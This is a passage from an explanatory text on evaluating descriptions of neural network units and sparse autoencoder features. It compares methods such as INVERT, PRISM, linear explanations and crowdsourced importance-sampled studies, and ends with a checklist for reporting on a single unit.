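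*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* defends on-off scoring by arguing that these features are zero on nearly all text. A prediction with only two values, zero and the average non-zero activation, could therefore capture most of their variance. We can check when this is true. If a feature is rarely active, and its activations have mean m and standard deviation s when it is, the two values capture a share of about

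m² / (m² + s²)

If the positive activations follow an exponential distribution, as the curve detector's did, s equals m and the share is only half. The argument works better for features whose positive activations cluster closely around their mean.

A poor score is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the feature has no simple meaning or that a model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scores based on a written explanation make these two possibilities hard to separate.

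### Asking people about more than the top images

Human judgement avoids relying on SigLIP or GPT-4, but it is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of the crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues that covered the whole activation range. Computing the exact correlation for a single description would require asking people about all 50,000 images in the probe dataset, which would cost about $600.

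A small random sample is cheaper but often useless. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, a random sample of 180 has only a one-in-six chance of including any. The study therefore uses importance sampling, which deliberately draws some images more often and then corrects for it. The correlation is an average over images,

ρ = average of (ā × c̄)

where ā is the unit's activation and c̄ the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The images that matter most are those where this product is large, whether positive or negative. SigLIP guesses c̄ in advance, and the method draws images in proportion to the estimated size of the product, with a 20% share of purely random draws. An image drawn 50 times as often as it would be at random then counts for one-fiftieth as much. This cut the number of images needed about thirteenfold.

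The second problem is that crowd workers make mistakes. The revised study put their error rate at about 23%, compared with 13% in the earlier version, which had tested five units with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard". If each worker errs with probability η, and k out of m workers report the concept, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is really there:

π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

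π is the probability that the concept is present, before anyone votes. With π = 0.05 and three workers, the concept is 66% likely to be present after a unanimous "yes" but only 15% likely after two "yes" votes out of three. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain. The Bayesian method needed about a third as many ratings per image to overcome the noise.

Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered 1,000 descriptions, generated by five methods for 100 units in ResNet-50 and 100 in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. For each description, three workers judged each of 180 images.

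Linear explanations restricted to a single concept did best, with an average correlation of 0.21. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.15 and INVERT, which ranks images by activation, averaged 0.13. Two methods built on large language models came last: MAIA, the agent that generates and edits its own test images, and Describe-and-Dissect, which describes a unit's top images. The researchers attribute these two methods' low scores to the uneven quality of their descriptions and their focus on the strongest activations. They think linear explanations did best because no other method in the comparison was fitted to the whole activation range.

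The researchers used SigLIP both to help write the winning descriptions and to set the starting probabilities π for interpreting the workers' votes. When they used the same π for every image, linear explanations still had the highest average, but their lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant in either network. So there is suggestive but not yet strong evidence that fitting the whole range produces a better one-concept label.

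### Ranks, quantiles and several labels

A method can also avoid choosing a threshold by using only the order of the activations. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which compares every image that has the concept with every image that doesn't. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the share of these pairs in which the image with the concept activates the unit more. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. INVERT searches for the concept, or the formula of the kind Mu and Andreas used, with the highest AUC.

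Ranking uses every activation but discards the sizes of the differences between them. Units A and B both have an AUC of 1 for "bus". Unit B also has an AUC of 0.96 for "large vehicle", because its activations for the tram, lorry and van (0.2 and 0.3) are slightly higher than those for most of the other images, but these differences may be only noise.

INVERT also tends to return narrow concepts unless the user sets a minimum size. For unit 88 of a ResNet18, it first returned recreational vehicles, trailer trucks and garbage trucks, which made up 0.3% of the images, with an AUC of 0.96. When the concept had to cover at least 1% of the images, INVERT returned a formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82. Bykov and colleagues call this a trade-off between simplicity and precision. A unit's published label therefore depends partly on the minimum size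 chosen.

INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the output units in three image classifiers, while Network Dissection did so for about 19%. This comparison favours INVERT because an output unit produces one number per image, and Network Dissection needs an activation map. On two networks that outline objects, both methods scored above 95%. INVERT has the practical advantage of needing only image labels, not object outlines.

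INVERT's labels still depend on the list of concepts. It labelled one ResNet18 unit "African chameleon", but when Bykov and colleagues added 100 images with text watermarks, half of them in Chinese, the label changed to "Chinese text" with an AUC of 0.99. This unit has one of the strongest connections to the network's "carton" class, so anyone relying on the first label would have missed that the network uses watermarks to recognise cartons.

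One simple change for language models is to show the explaining model examples from more of the activation range. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares three ways of choosing them. Top examples produced short, specific descriptions that did not cover the rest of the distribution. Random activating examples produced descriptions that covered more of it but sometimes fitted the top examples less well. Examples taken evenly from each tenth of the distribution sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be useful.

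Some features have few activations to sample. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, 30% of features activated no more than 200 times in ten million tokens, and 15% never activated. This was partly because the passages were shorter than those used in training. With passages of the original length, only 5% never activated.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each unit five descriptions. PRISM gathers 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and asks a language model to describe each group. It can therefore find several meanings among strong activations, but not a meaning that appears only at moderate ones.

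To test a description, the researchers generated texts that match it and calculated how often these activated the unit more than ordinary texts did (the AUC). In GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions per neuron averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for single descriptions written with the method of Bills and colleagues. The average across all five PRISM descriptions was 0.65.

Choosing the best of five descriptions raises the score even when all five are wrong. When the researchers gave each neuron five descriptions of other neurons, the average score was 0.52, close to chance, but the best description still scored 0.65. PRISM's best description, at 0.85, should therefore be compared with 0.65 rather than with chance. It still clearly beats that baseline, but the margin is 0.20 instead of 0.35.

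### Tuning curves for network units

A tuning curve can describe a unit's whole activation range without a list of concepts. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network trained for image classification*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested AlexNet's units with simple shapes that experimenters had used to study neurons in monkey V4. These shapes differ in how sharply their outlines curve and where the curves lie.

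Many units responded most strongly to a particular curvature at a particular position on the outline, and still did when the shape moved, much like well-studied V4 neurons. The photographs that most activated some of these units, especially those in the middle layers, also seemed consistent with a preference for object boundaries.

Such an experiment can show whether a response changes gradually or jumps, which a correlation with a yes-or-no concept can't. For unit A, we could draw a van and lengthen it in small steps until it became a bus. But the experimenter has to guess which property to vary, and changing only the colour of the bus might produce a flat curve that reveals very little. A unit may also respond differently to isolated shapes than to the same shapes in a photograph, so Rust and Movshon's advice to finish with a test on natural images applies too.

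### Longer, harder to read and still only about inputs

A description with more parts has more chances to fit, so a better score may reflect only its length. The table gives the average correlations that Oikarinen and colleagues report between real activations and SigLIP's predictions.

| Method | Concepts per description | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
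| INVERT | 1 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Linear, from labels | 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Linear, from SigLIP | 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Compositional Explanations | 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| INVERT | 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | 15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Linear, from SigLIP | 4.7 (ResNet-50), 1.8 (ViT-B/16) | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Longer descriptions can score worse than shorter ones. The clustered method uses fifteen concepts and does worse than a single well-chosen one. Its concepts come from Broden, which lacks the animal species that many of these units respond to. INVERT's score for ViT-B/16 fell when it used three concepts instead of one. An unnecessary concept can lower the score because the test images are separate from those used for fitting.

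In ResNet-50, though, most of the advantage of linear explanations comes from their length. With one concept, they lead CLIP-Dissect by 0.05, and the additional concepts add another 0.14. The longer descriptions can still be accurate, since a unit that responds to several things needs several terms, but a fair comparison should either fix the number of concepts or report it next to the score.

The added terms can also make a description harder to use. The formula for one ResNet-50 unit adds seafood, crustaceans and wind instruments. CLIP-Dissect labelled the same unit "lobster", while Network Dissection and MILAN both labelled it as hands. People hold crabs and flutes in their hands, so the longer formula may list settings where hands appear without naming what activates the unit.

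People also struggle with the middle of the range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, participants saw the images that activated a unit most and least, and had to judge which other images activated it strongly. According to Oikarinen and Weng, the result shows that people often understand a unit's very highest activations, but quickly find it difficult to understand a larger part of the range.

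This is a good reason to doubt that every unit has a short description in words. It is weaker evidence that middle activations are meaningless, because the participants saw examples only from the two extremes. Someone who had seen only skiers and beaches would have little reason to expect unit 136 to respond moderately to dogs.

The most serious limitation is that even a perfect prediction of a unit's activations wouldn't show what the network does with them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature in Gemma 2 that makes the model produce words about reputation. Unlike this effect, the inputs that activate the feature have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

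For such features, the paper proposes intervention scoring. The model writes text once normally and once with the feature altered. A second language model reads each version and estimates how likely the proposed description is. The score is the average increase in the logarithm of that probability. A strong enough intervention could force the model to repeat one word and so look perfectly interpretable, so the paper compares only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

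### What to report about one unit

*Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks that an explanation cover most of a feature's activations in one or two sentences and hold up when tested on edge cases and weaker activations. Readers also need some numbers to judge whether it does. At a minimum, a report on one unit should include:

- The layer, the way of reducing an activation map to one number, the range of activations and the share that are exactly zero.
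- The probe dataset, the available concepts and how often the named concept appears.
- The average activation for the concept and for things that resemble it, with example inputs from the top, middle and bottom of the range.
- The correlation between predicted and real activations on random inputs not used for fitting, the number of concepts in the description, and the score of an equally long description taken from another unit.
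- The threshold, precision and hit rate, if the report calls the unit a detector.
- The effect of changing the activation, and the value that replaced it, if the report claims that the network uses the unit for something.

Unit A's activations on ten photographs range from 0 to 9.1, and two are exactly zero. They average 8.9 for the two buses, 6.5 for the three other large vehicles and 1.3 for everything else. The activations correlate at 0.66 with "bus" and 0.94 with the two-concept formula, but both figures come from the images used for fitting, and nobody has tried descriptions from other units. A threshold of 8.5 separates the buses from the rest without error, though the tram is only 0.3 below it. Nobody has changed the unit's activation to see what happens, so its role in the network is unknown.
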